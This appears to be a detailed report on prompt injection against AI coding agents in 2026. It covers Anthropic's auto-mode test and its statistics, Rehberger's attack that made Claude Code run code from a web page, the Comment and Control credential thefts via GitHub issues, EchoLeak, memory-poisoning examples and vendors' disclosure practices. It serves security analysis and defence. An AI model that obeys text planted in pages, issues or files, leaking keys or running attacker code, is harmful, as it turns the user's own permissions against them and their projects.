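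Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the model's card again has a section on prompt injection in agents. But the sharpest public dispute about such measurements concerns Opus 5 and auto mode.

### Anthropic's test of auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August, they approved 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but users had fallen into the habit of approving them without reading them.

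In auto mode, a second model, instead of the user, checks each action. It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Separate software scans for signs of an attack in the web pages and files that Claude reads, and adds a warning when it finds any. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode from 14 August unless the user had chosen otherwise.

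To support the decision, Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from the company Trajectory Labs. The testers examined Claude Code 2.1.205 and OpenAI's Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July. They ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as stolen data, financial fraud or an attempt to phish the user's password.

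With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts worked against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a comparable automatic check, succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%). With Codex's restrictions off, 137 attempts succeeded (19.03%).

Anthropic disclosed that it set Claude to "high" reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol to "max", so that setting did not handicap its competitor. It noted that OpenAI had just updated its automatic check, which could change the result. It also said that Trajectory Labs had built its own browser connection for both agents, so the test left out the protections in each company's browser extension.

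The same article reports that when Claude Code ran with no permission checks, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Because the attacks almost never worked even without checks, the zero can't show how much protection auto mode adds. The test is much better evidence that the models themselves resist this kind of attack.

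The attacks may have been weak because they were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. Anthropic mentions this to show that every model faced unfamiliar attacks, which makes the comparison fairer. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models to correct the weaknesses these attacks exploited in Opus 4.7, while OpenAI would have had less reason to train against them.

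The automatic check did worse in other tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Both tests measured whether the check catches harmful actions, not how often a stranger's text can lead Claude to attempt them.

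Willison responded the next day. He accepted that auto mode was better than asking a tired human to keep clicking "OK", but said it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would love to believe Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude Code, but wanted "more independent confirmation". He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would protect a user whose agent had been told to install a malicious software package.

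Some of Anthropic's staff had sounded more confident than the article. Cat Wu told a conference audience in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Thariq Shihipar, a colleague who appeared with Wu, later joked that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta", a reference to Willison's rule of thumb. The article stated that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

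### Two outside attacks on auto mode

*Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported on 12 August that an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode had worked in six of ten trials. Two weeks later, Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind the month of AI bugs in 2025, reported a similar result in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, published under the name wunderwuzzi (2026). He had set out to test how the 0.00% figure held up against a targeted attack.

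In Rehberger's test, the user asked Claude Code to summarise a web page, and the agent ran the attacker's code on the user's computer. The code opened the calculator, a customary and harmless way to show that an attacker can run code on a machine. Rehberger tried three variants five times each. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* lists three, three and four successes, hence the reported range of 60 to 80%.

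| | Trajectory Labs' test for Anthropic | Rehberger's test |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the attacks when built | Claude Opus 4.7 | Opus 5 in auto mode |
| Variety | 72 scenarios | Three variants |
| Runs of each | 10 | 5 |
| Attacker's goal | Irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud | Running code on the user's computer |
| Successes against Opus 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 | 10 of 15 |

With three successes in only five runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95%. Pooling all fifteen runs, even though the variants differ, narrows the range to roughly 38 to 88%. Even 38% is far above any rate in Anthropic's test, so the small sample doesn't explain the disagreement.

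The 60 to 80% figure also covers only one attack, which Rehberger developed for this purpose, and it leaves out any drafts that failed. It is the chance that this attack works on someone whose agent opens the page, not the chance that a typical hostile web page hijacks Claude Code. Rehberger called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", as quoted in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

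He thinks the attack worked because each of Claude's actions looked harmless on its own. The automatic check examines the actions Claude is about to take but, as veganmosfet explains, not the content those actions return. This protects the check from being hijacked by the same hostile text, but also gives it less information about why Claude is doing something.

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, Anthropic called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier" and not a security guarantee. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", according to Crosley. The company did not respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site, and had made no public statement on the finding when The Next Web wrote about it. Rehberger's paraphrase is therefore the only account of Anthropic's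 reasons.

Anthropic's reply is consistent with the caveats in its August article, but it fits less well with the prominence the company gave to a test in which no attack succeeded. A customer could easily mistake that result for the guarantee that Anthropic declined to give Rehberger. Anthropic can fairly answer that it compared auto mode with a human who approves 97% of requests, and Rehberger's work doesn't show that such a human would have stopped his attack.

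The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that worked on both Claude Code in auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex with its automatic check, in their standard configurations. The hostile text was in a software library that a user had asked the agent to examine for security flaws. People who use agents to defend software have to examine code they don't trust.

### What zero out of 720 can tell a customer

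Zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't rule out a small success rate. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − *p*)^720. Statisticians conventionally find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5% and treat any higher value as implausible. Here that value is about 0.4%, or one success in 240 attempts. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate.

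The 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios with ten runs each, so they were not really independent. If Claude ignores a hostile email once, it will probably ignore the same email the next time, so nine repeats add less information than nine new emails would. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 separate observations, and the upper limit would rise to about 4%. The right figure presumably lies between that and the limit for 720 independent attempts. By the same calculation, zero successes in the 129 browser scenarios from the Opus 5 card would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

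Neither limit applies to Rehberger's attack. The calculation estimates how often attacks succeed when they come from the same pool as the tested ones. Someone who studies auto mode and keeps revising an attack until it works isn't drawing from that pool. Running each of the 72 scenarios a thousand times would have narrowed the estimate for those scenarios but provided no information about his attack.

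Boris Cherny of Anthropic worded his claim in a way that allows for this. According to Rehberger, he posted that layers of defence could reduce attack success to approximately zero on "unseen attacks", meaning attacks that were not in the model's training. That is useful, since most attackers will probably reuse known techniques, but it is weak evidence of how the defences would hold against an attacker who has practised on the model.

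### How small chances add up

Even a low success rate can be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1% per attempt, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach the same chance, and sending that many emails costs almost nothing.

An attacker who doesn't need a particular victim can also spread attempts over many people. If 100,000 agents read a web page and 0.1% of them follow the instructions injected in it, the attacker has hijacked 100 of them. A company may be pleased with that rate, and it may well be an acceptable risk for any single user, but the company still has to deal with 100 hijacked agents.

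Repeated attempts do not always raise the success rate this quickly. If each attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts. Their rate was only 78.6% after 200. Attackers must have succeeded almost at once in some scenarios, and they never succeeded in about a fifth of them. An attacker who keeps sending the same sort of message to a resistant agent is mostly wasting time and gives the vendor more chances to notice.

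But an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Assuming independence can therefore make the danger look either too large or too small. The assumption is most useful as a warning against treating the success rate per attempt as a customer's risk over a year.

The same arithmetic shows why readers of a system card need to know whether a percentage counts attempts or scenarios. If the 0.41% reported for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 were a share of individual attempts, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would have a 56% chance of getting through. If it were the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts worked, the agent would be very resistant.

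### Researchers from the labs against published defences

Ten months before Rehberger's test, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) showed that static tests can be badly misleading. In the paper, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of the defences reworded the prompt, some retrained the model, some filtered incoming text and others hid a test inside the input to detect tampering. Their developers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them.

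Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences, adjusting their attacks to each one. They used several kinds of automated search and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the human attackers beat every defence they faced.

The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as from universities, so some of the strongest evidence against confident claims about security has come from the labs' own employees. Carlini, who helped lead the study, is also credited as a contributor to Anthropic's August article on auto mode. Researchers at the labs, as well as outsiders, understand adaptive attacks and worry about them.

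The study is limited as evidence about current products. It allowed attackers plenty of computing power and many attempts, and it mostly tested defences one at a time, whereas a product such as Claude Code combines several. Models have also become much harder to attack since then. The study therefore doesn't show that 90% of determined attacks on a 2026 agent would succeed, but it does show that a defence can stop nearly all prepared attacks and still fail against someone who designs an attack around it, as happened with auto mode.

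Later work has narrowed this gap but not closed it. He and colleagues trained small models with a new method and tested them on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 selected tasks. This was a hard test because the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against an unprotected model. Zorz also reports that one of the hardened models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 65% compared with 62%, so its resistance did not come from refusing to work.

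### When thousands of attacks are mostly one attack

Labs increasingly use automated attackers to find weaknesses and then train their agents on the results, as OpenAI did with Atlas. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested the assumption that attackers with more successes provide better training material, and found reasons to doubt it.

The researchers ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against one of the models, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack not used in training either one. In its worst result, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed to resist 19 attacks on 40 tasks, compared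 with 11 for the other copy in its worst result.

The researchers tried four combinations of model and training method. The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of them, but in two of those three the difference was only one or two tasks out of 40. In the fourth combination, the larger collection did better by one task. The experiment is good evidence that more successes don't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that they make it worse.

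The proposed explanation has better support. An automated attacker is rewarded whenever an attack works, so once it finds a successful trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, the reward does little to push it toward others. Both programs also reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's creators had found that their program could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

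He and colleagues therefore used a language model to describe the trick behind each successful attack and grouped the descriptions. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the tricks an attacker had found so far could explain a set of unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20 on one model and 0.35 on the other. PISmith stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds. When the researchers rewarded an attacker for finding new tricks, it reached about 0.60 and 0.77. The scores depend on a language model's judgement and on one family of unfamiliar attacks, so the exact values matter less than the finding that RL-Hammer and PISmith stopped improving early.

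Public tests also lack variety. Chang and colleagues classified attacks by nine properties, such as whether the hostile text is visible to the user and whether it takes effect only when some condition is met. Most of the nine widely used test sets they examined covered only a small part of the range. Even combined, the nine sets lacked 13% of the possible pairs of properties. The researchers then altered 40 AgentDojo cases to fill some of the gaps, and some of the new versions succeeded where the selected originals had failed.

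In one of their examples, a stranger's document plants a false rule in an assistant's long-term memory. The assistant does nothing unusual that day, but in a later session it treats the rule as its own trusted guidance. A test that ends when the first task is complete would record that the attack failed.

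## Disclosure timelines: how reported attacks were handled

AI companies have handled reports of hijacked agents very differently. Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed and closed his report. A year earlier, Microsoft had treated an attack on its office assistant as a critical vulnerability, fixed it and assigned a CVE. In another case, Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid for reports of the same kind of attack, but none had issued a CVE or an advisory by the time the researchers went public. The dates in such cases show how long a vendor knew about a problem before its customers did.

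The table covers ten responses to six sets of findings. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, discovered the attack he calls Comment and Control and confirmed it on further products with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. Aim Labs, a security research group, found EchoLeak. In the other rows, the first company named is the one that made the report. Where accounts give only the month of a report, the last column shows the shortest and longest possible intervals. A dash marks a detail that the main published accounts leave out.

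| Report and vendor | Reported | First response | Severity | Payment | Fix | CVE | Advisory | Published | Days from report to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control, Anthropic | Oct 2025 | Asked if credentials could leak | 9.4 | $100 | One command blocked, documentation updated | None | None | 15 Apr 2026 | 166–196 |
| Comment and Control, Google | Oct or Nov 2025 | – | – | $1,337 | Instructions added to system prompt | None | None | 15 Apr 2026 | 136–196 |
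| Comment and Control, GitHub | Feb 2026 | Closed as a known issue | – | $500 | Further limits under study | None | None | 15 Apr 2026 | 46–73 |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft | Jan 2025 | – | 9.3 | – | May 2025, on Microsoft's servers | CVE-2025-32711 | Yes | 11 June 2025 | 131–161 |
| Oasis Security, Anthropic | – | – | – | – | One flaw fixed, two pending | – | – | 18 Mar 2026 | – |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | 29 Apr 2026 | – | – | – | 5 May 2026 | – | – | On or after 5 May 2026 | 6 or more |
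| Novee Security, Anthropic | – | – | – | – | Several patches | CVE-2026-54316 | – | Late July 2026 | – |
| Novee Security, Google | – | – | 10.0 | – | Trust rules changed | CVE-2026-12537 | – | Late July 2026 | – |
| Novee Security, OpenAI | – | – | – | – | Own workflows hardened, risk documented | – | – | Late July 2026 | – |
| OX Security, Anthropic | – | Called it expected behaviour | – | – | Declined | At least 10, for products built on the protocol | – | 15 Apr 2026 | – |

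### Comment and Control

Programmers use GitHub to store code and work on it together. A stranger can open an issue to report a problem or make a request, or open a pull request to propose a change to the code. GitHub Actions runs automatic jobs in response, and in some projects one of these jobs is an agent that answers the issue or reviews the change. The agent has to read what the stranger wrote, and the machine it runs on often holds credentials, such as the key that lets the project use a paid AI model.

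Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026) describes attacks on three such agents. Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws in proposed code, posted an Anthropic key and a GitHub access token in its review. Google's Gemini CLI Action published its key in a reply to an issue. GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code on its own, exposed four credentials. GitHub had given Copilot three additional safeguards against such leaks, and Guan got past all of them.

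The Copilot attack needed someone at the project to assign the stranger's issue to the agent, although that person would not have seen the hostile text. The other two agents could start without action from anyone at the project. Guan gives no success rates, and it is unclear how many projects were exposed. By default, GitHub withholds credentials from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the project. Guan acknowledges this but says some projects use settings that make the credentials available.

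Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), published by The Register, says the company asked whether the attack could also expose credentials, and Guan showed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. It blocked one command he had used and updated its documentation to warn that the tool "should only be used to review trusted PRs" (pull requests). Guan objected that other commands could retrieve the same information.

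The scope of Anthropic's bounty programme may explain why it paid only $100 despite the score of 9.4. Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

Google paid $1,337 and added protective instructions to the agent's system prompt. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said the agent still had the same tools, so the underlying danger had not changed. VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* dates Google's handling of the report to October and November 2025.

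GitHub received the Copilot report in February 2026 and closed it. It called the problem a known issue that posed no significant security risk, and said its staff could not reproduce it. Both statements could be true if GitHub knew about the general weakness but could not get this particular attack to work. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had meant to keep these credentials away from the agent. GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500 in March. It still called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation", but said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

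Guan published his account on 15 April 2026. He told Lyons he knew for sure that some users were still on a vulnerable version and that, without an advisory, "those users may never know they are vulnerable". None of the three companies answered Lyons's questions, so their reasons are known mainly from the replies that Guan quotes.

He agrees with the vendors about the nature of the problem more than the dispute suggests. He writes that the injected text is not a bug, because "it is context that the agent is designed to process". He also recommends configuring each agent with only the tools and credentials its job requires. He and the vendors disagree mainly about whether a company that knows of such a danger has to notify the people already exposed to it.

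### What users miss without a CVE

Software teams often pin a tool to one version, which means their systems keep using that version until somebody changes the setting. This is sensible because a new release may break something or even contain malicious code. But a team that pins a version doesn't receive fixes automatically, so it has to find out when that version becomes dangerous.

Most teams use a scanner for this, so they can learn about a flaw without following security news. The scanner lists the software a company has installed and compares it with a database of known flaws. For example, GitLab's database entry for CVE-2026-24052, a flaw in Claude Code, lists every version before 1.0.111 as affected. GitLab advises customers to upgrade and offers its own scanner to find the flaw in their projects.

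The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* pointed out that scanners had nothing to look for in the case of Comment and Control. A team that had installed Claude Code Security Review in the summer of 2025 would have learned of the problem only by rereading the documentation or seeing press coverage. Upgrading might not have been enough, because the team also needed to replace any key that had already been stolen. Lyons reported that an attacker could remove the visible traces from GitHub afterwards. An advisory could have told teams which dates and records to check.

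Even when a flaw has a CVE, the notice may not reach the people affected. In late 2025, Claude Code had a flaw that made its sandbox allow all outgoing traffic when a user set it to block all outgoing traffic. The flaw's CVE was listed under the name of a software library inside Claude Code. Guan complained in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* that most users did not know this library existed, and that Anthropic never warned them their sandbox had effectively been off.

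The vendors have a reasonable case for relying on documentation. A CVE is most useful when there is a safe version to install. If Anthropic never designed its reviewer to resist prompt injection, then every version is unsafe with a stranger's pull request, and a scanner would raise the same alarm for all of them. A team could resolve the alarm only by changing how it used the tool, and Anthropic's documentation explains how, for instance by requiring a maintainer's approval before the agent reads an outsider's work. The team also knows which contributors it trusts, and Anthropic does not. (The companies' replies to Guan were brief, so this is partly a reconstruction of their reasoning.)

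This argument is stronger for new customers than for existing ones. Someone installing the tool will probably read the instructions, but someone who installed it months ago has little reason to look at them again. Anthropic could have sent existing users the same advice in an advisory without promising a fix, and the lack of a fix would not have ruled out a CVE. Restricting a security reviewer to trusted pull requests is also awkward, because a project has the most reason to check code from strangers.

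### EchoLeak: a CVE for a service with no versions

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

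TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and the official description "AI command injection". Its severity score was 9.3. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft told customers that nobody had exploited the flaw and that they did not need to do anything. Customers had to trust Microsoft that nobody had exploited it, because only the company has the records to check.

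Willison called the attack an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. So a large vendor had assigned a CVE to a fairly typical prompt injection ten months before Guan's publication, which shows that this kind of attack can receive one.

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so no customer could have stayed on an old version, and the official GCVE record has a dash in place of the affected version. Copilot customers received a CVE even though they had nothing to install. Users of Anthropic's and Google's GitHub tools received none, although many of them did need to change something. Security staff could still use the EchoLeak identifier to ask Microsoft about the months when their data had been exposed.

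Microsoft also owns GitHub, which handled the Copilot coding agent's leak differently in 2026. One of Rehberger's August 2025 findings about GitHub Copilot had already become CVE-2025-53773, as Willison noted at the time. A customer therefore can't predict from the company, or even the product, whether a report will lead to a public identifier.

### Oasis and Microsoft report flaws to Anthropic

Oasis Security, a company that sells access controls for AI agents, found three flaws in Anthropic's chatbot service that together could have let an attacker extract private material from a person's past conversations. The attack worked on an ordinary account with no outside tools connected, but the victim had to open a link and send a prompt that looked harmless. Luz's *Claudy Day* (2026), which Oasis published on 18 March, reported that Anthropic had fixed the prompt injection and was still working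 on the other two flaws. Oasis updated the page on 27 May, and it still described that work as under way, though the update may have concerned something else.

Luz praised Anthropic's responsiveness but did not say when Oasis had reported the flaws, so readers can't calculate how long the repair took. As with GitLab's repair, "fixed" means Anthropic closed one route, in this case a way to hide text from the user, not that the model became more resistant.

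Microsoft's threat intelligence team examined Claude Code Action, a tool that runs Claude in GitHub's automated jobs and is separate from the security reviewer Guan had attacked. Anthropic had anticipated that a stranger might hijack the agent, so the tool could run commands in isolation, without access to credentials. But it read files outside that isolation, which let the researchers obtain the project's Anthropic key. Microsoft says they reported the problem on 29 April 2026 and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on 5 May, in version 2.1.128.

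Anthropic took six days, far less than the months Microsoft needed for EchoLeak. It could move quickly because it had found a specific gap in ordinary software and didn't have to change the model. But Microsoft mentions no CVE in its account, so a team pinned to version 2.1.127 might have learned of the danger only from Microsoft's blog.

The finding also supports Guan's criticism of Anthropic's earlier repair. Two weeks before Microsoft's report, he had warned that blocking individual commands was "whack-a-mole", and here a different tool gave access to the same kind of secret. Anthropic again blocked particular routes. Microsoft advised teams to also give each workflow its own key with minimal permissions and watch for unusual use. These measures limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key, even if they find another route.

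### Novee Security tests the vendors' own projects

Elad Meged of Novee Security tested Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's coding agents in the companies' own GitHub projects, with default settings. Vendors often point out that an attack depends on how the customer set up the product, but here they couldn't blame users, as Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* observed. Novee disclosed individual flaws in late July 2026, and Meged presented the full attacks at Black Hat on 5 August.

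Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, compared the three cases. A stranger could file an issue that made Claude Code run their code and expose Anthropic and GitHub credentials. Gemini CLI also exposed credentials, which an attacker might have used to tamper with software that Google distributes. In OpenAI's workflow, one Codex agent could leave a file of instructions that the next agent would follow.

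Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316. Google rated its flaw 10.0, the maximum severity, and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when no person is present. The change could break some customers' existing setups, which vendors usually try to avoid. OpenAI separated the stages of its own workflow and documented the file as an untrusted input.

PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* lists the versions affected by Google's flaw, CVE-2026-12537, as Gemini CLI before 0.39.1 and its GitHub tool before 0.1.22. A team that pins its versions can quickly check whether it is affected. Enterprise DNA says one of the Claude Code flaws affects versions 0.2.54 to 2.1.162. That range includes 2.1.128, so a team that upgraded to that version in May to fix the flaw Microsoft found, and stayed there, was still vulnerable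 to the flaw Novee found.

OpenAI's response shows why vendors might reasonably prefer documentation. The danger came from the way one workflow passed files between agents, and there may have been no faulty version of Codex to replace. But Novee counted comparable configurations, across the vendors, in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. OpenAI's repair of its own project did not fix the others, whose owners would need to find the new documentation and recognise their own setup in it.

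Novee's tests also weaken the argument that clear instructions are enough. The companies that wrote the instructions had run their own agents in unsafe configurations, so ordinary customers seem unlikely to do better. PointGuard AI reported no confirmed widespread exploitation when the findings came out, which suggests the disclosure came in time for many projects.

### OX Security and the Model Context Protocol

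The same day Guan published Comment and Control, OX Security accused Anthropic of leaving a dangerous design in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic created MCP in 2024, and other AI companies have since adopted it.

An application can use MCP to start a tool as a program on the same computer. It passes the details to Anthropic's developer kit, which runs the resulting command without checking it. If outsiders can influence those details, they may be able to run their own commands. This conventional software problem need not involve prompt injection, but it raised the same question of whether the vendor should fix a known danger or leave it to customers.

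OX asked Anthropic repeatedly to change the kits, and Anthropic replied each time that they worked as intended. Published versions of its reply contradict each other. The Register's opinion piece *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the design "does not represent a secure default". Zealynx's *Anthropic MCP SDK Vulnerability (April 2026)* reports Anthropic as saying that the design is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking the input. Zealynx's version fits better with Anthropic's refusal to change anything, so The Register's quotation probably contains an error.

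ARMO, another security company, agreed with Anthropic on the technical question. It argued that starting a local program is the purpose of this type of connection and is no riskier than installing any other software package. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* called this "technically substantive and practically irrelevant", because so many developers had made the same mistake. It counted more than 14 CVEs in products built on MCP, while The Register had counted ten.

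ARMO is right that a feature for running commands isn't a flaw merely because it runs commands. But when experienced teams keep misusing a tool in the same way, a safer default would probably prevent more harm than another warning. Changing the default could break applications that use the feature properly, so caution is reasonable. The scale of the danger is uncertain, since OX said up to 200,000 servers were at risk, while Zealynx counted about 7,000 public ones.

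Anthropic no longer controls the MCP standard alone. It donated MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*. That could complicate a change to the protocol, but Anthropic defended the design on its merits and did not say the decision was someone else's. Meanwhile, the makers of individual products have fixed their CVEs one at a time. Each fix helps the users of that product, but a developer who starts a new application still gets the old default.

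### What published timelines leave out

Researchers write most of these timelines, and a vendor's account can considerably change how the handling of a report looks. After Comment and Control, Guan accused Anthropic of silently patching another flaw, which let Claude Code contact internet addresses that the user had prohibited. He had reported it through the bug bounty, and Anthropic had marked it as a duplicate. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own staff had found the flaw earlier, and that they had published the corrected code on 27 March 2026 and released it on 31 March, before Guan's report arrived on 3 April.

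Those dates explain why Anthropic called the report a duplicate. They also make "silently" only partly fair, since anyone could have read the corrected code, though few users read code changes. According to Guan, Anthropic had not assigned a CVE or mentioned the flaw in its release notes, although the flaw had been present since October 2025. Anthropic's reply, as SecurityWeek reported it, did not address that complaint.

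Cases that go smoothly rarely attract attention. Radical Notion's *Anthropic Vulnerabilities* counted 39 CVEs for Anthropic's products by August 2026. One of them, CVE-2026-55607, allowed code to run outside Claude Code's sandbox if a user opened a malicious project containing a prompt injection. The notice in GitLab's database includes thanks to the person who reported the flaw. According to the notice, most users received the fix automatically and the rest should update. Anthropic handled this flaw much as a critic would want, and it led to no public dispute. Collections of well-known cases, including the table, therefore make vendors look worse than a random sample of reports would.

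Rejected reports can remain unpublished. Guan reported to Anthropic and GitHub through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Under the default setting in HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days of a disclosure request if neither side objects. Reports closed as duplicates or as "Informative" don't qualify for this automatic publication. The public usually learns about them only if the researcher writes about them, as Guan and Rehberger did.

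Researchers' failed attempts are mostly missing too. Microsoft, unusually, mentions that an AI model spent an hour looking for flaws in Claude Code Action and found nothing useful, before the team gave it the code and directed the search. The table can't show whether vendors are slow to reply, because its column for first responses is mostly blank. Researchers tend to record when they reported a flaw and when it was fixed, but not the messages in between.

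Anthropic publishes much fuller records about flaws in other people's software than about flaws in its own. Its public dashboard of vulnerabilities found by Claude shows that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic also posts cryptographic hashes of findings that are still secret, so that outsiders can later check it hasn't altered them. The policy behind the dashboard, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, generally excludes reports that outsiders make to Anthropic. Similar figures for those reports would show how many the company rejects and how long it takes to handle the rest.

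### Whether practice changed during 2026

Anthropic and Google had issued no CVEs for Comment and Control when Guan published in April. By August, each had a CVE for a similar attack that began with a stranger's text on GitHub. Public criticism may have contributed to this change, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

Anthropic did build up its capacity to handle disclosures over the same period. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that on 28 July the company joined the organisations that can assign CVE identifiers. It has also hired Lindsey Cerkovnik to lead its work on vulnerability disclosure. In April she had argued on CISA's behalf that AI companies should have a larger role in the CVE programme, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Companies Urged to Enhance Role in CVE Program Amid Rising Vulnerabilities*.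 A company that assigns its own identifiers can act faster, but it is also the first to decide whether a report about its product describes a vulnerability.

The evidence for a change in policy is weaker. Microsoft had assigned a CVE to EchoLeak in 2025, and flaws in Anthropic's software had received CVEs before Guan went public. Novee's findings came out around the time Anthropic gained its new status, so the status may have had little to do with CVE-2026-54316. Rehberger's account of his closed report on auto mode came later, in late August.

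A simpler explanation fits the cases fairly well. Vendors tend to assign a CVE when their software fails to enforce a limit and they can name a version that fixes it. They tend to rely on documentation when the model follows hostile text while using permissions the customer gave it. GitHub's handling of the Copilot leak is the clearest exception. Guan had defeated three safeguards that GitHub built to prevent such leaks, but GitHub still classed the result as a known limitation.

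## What bug bounty programmes accept and reject

The rules of bug bounty programmes help explain why Anthropic paid Guan only $100, and GitHub only $500, for hijacking their agents. The largest AI companies generally pay for a prompt injection only if the researcher shows that it can harm someone else. Most AI vendors have no written rule about prompt injection.

### What 264 vendors put in writing

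In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports of flaws. They took the companies from Gartner's product lists, which include both frontier labs and makers of data analysis software. They searched company websites and bug bounty platforms, found 168 policies, and tracked changes to them up to August 2025. They presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

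One study found no way to report a flaw, not even an email address, at 96 of the companies it examined (36%). About 40% offered rewards, compared with 72% of the hundred largest American companies, a figure the study takes from a market research firm. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI issues in their policies, though the share was 48% among those that make models.

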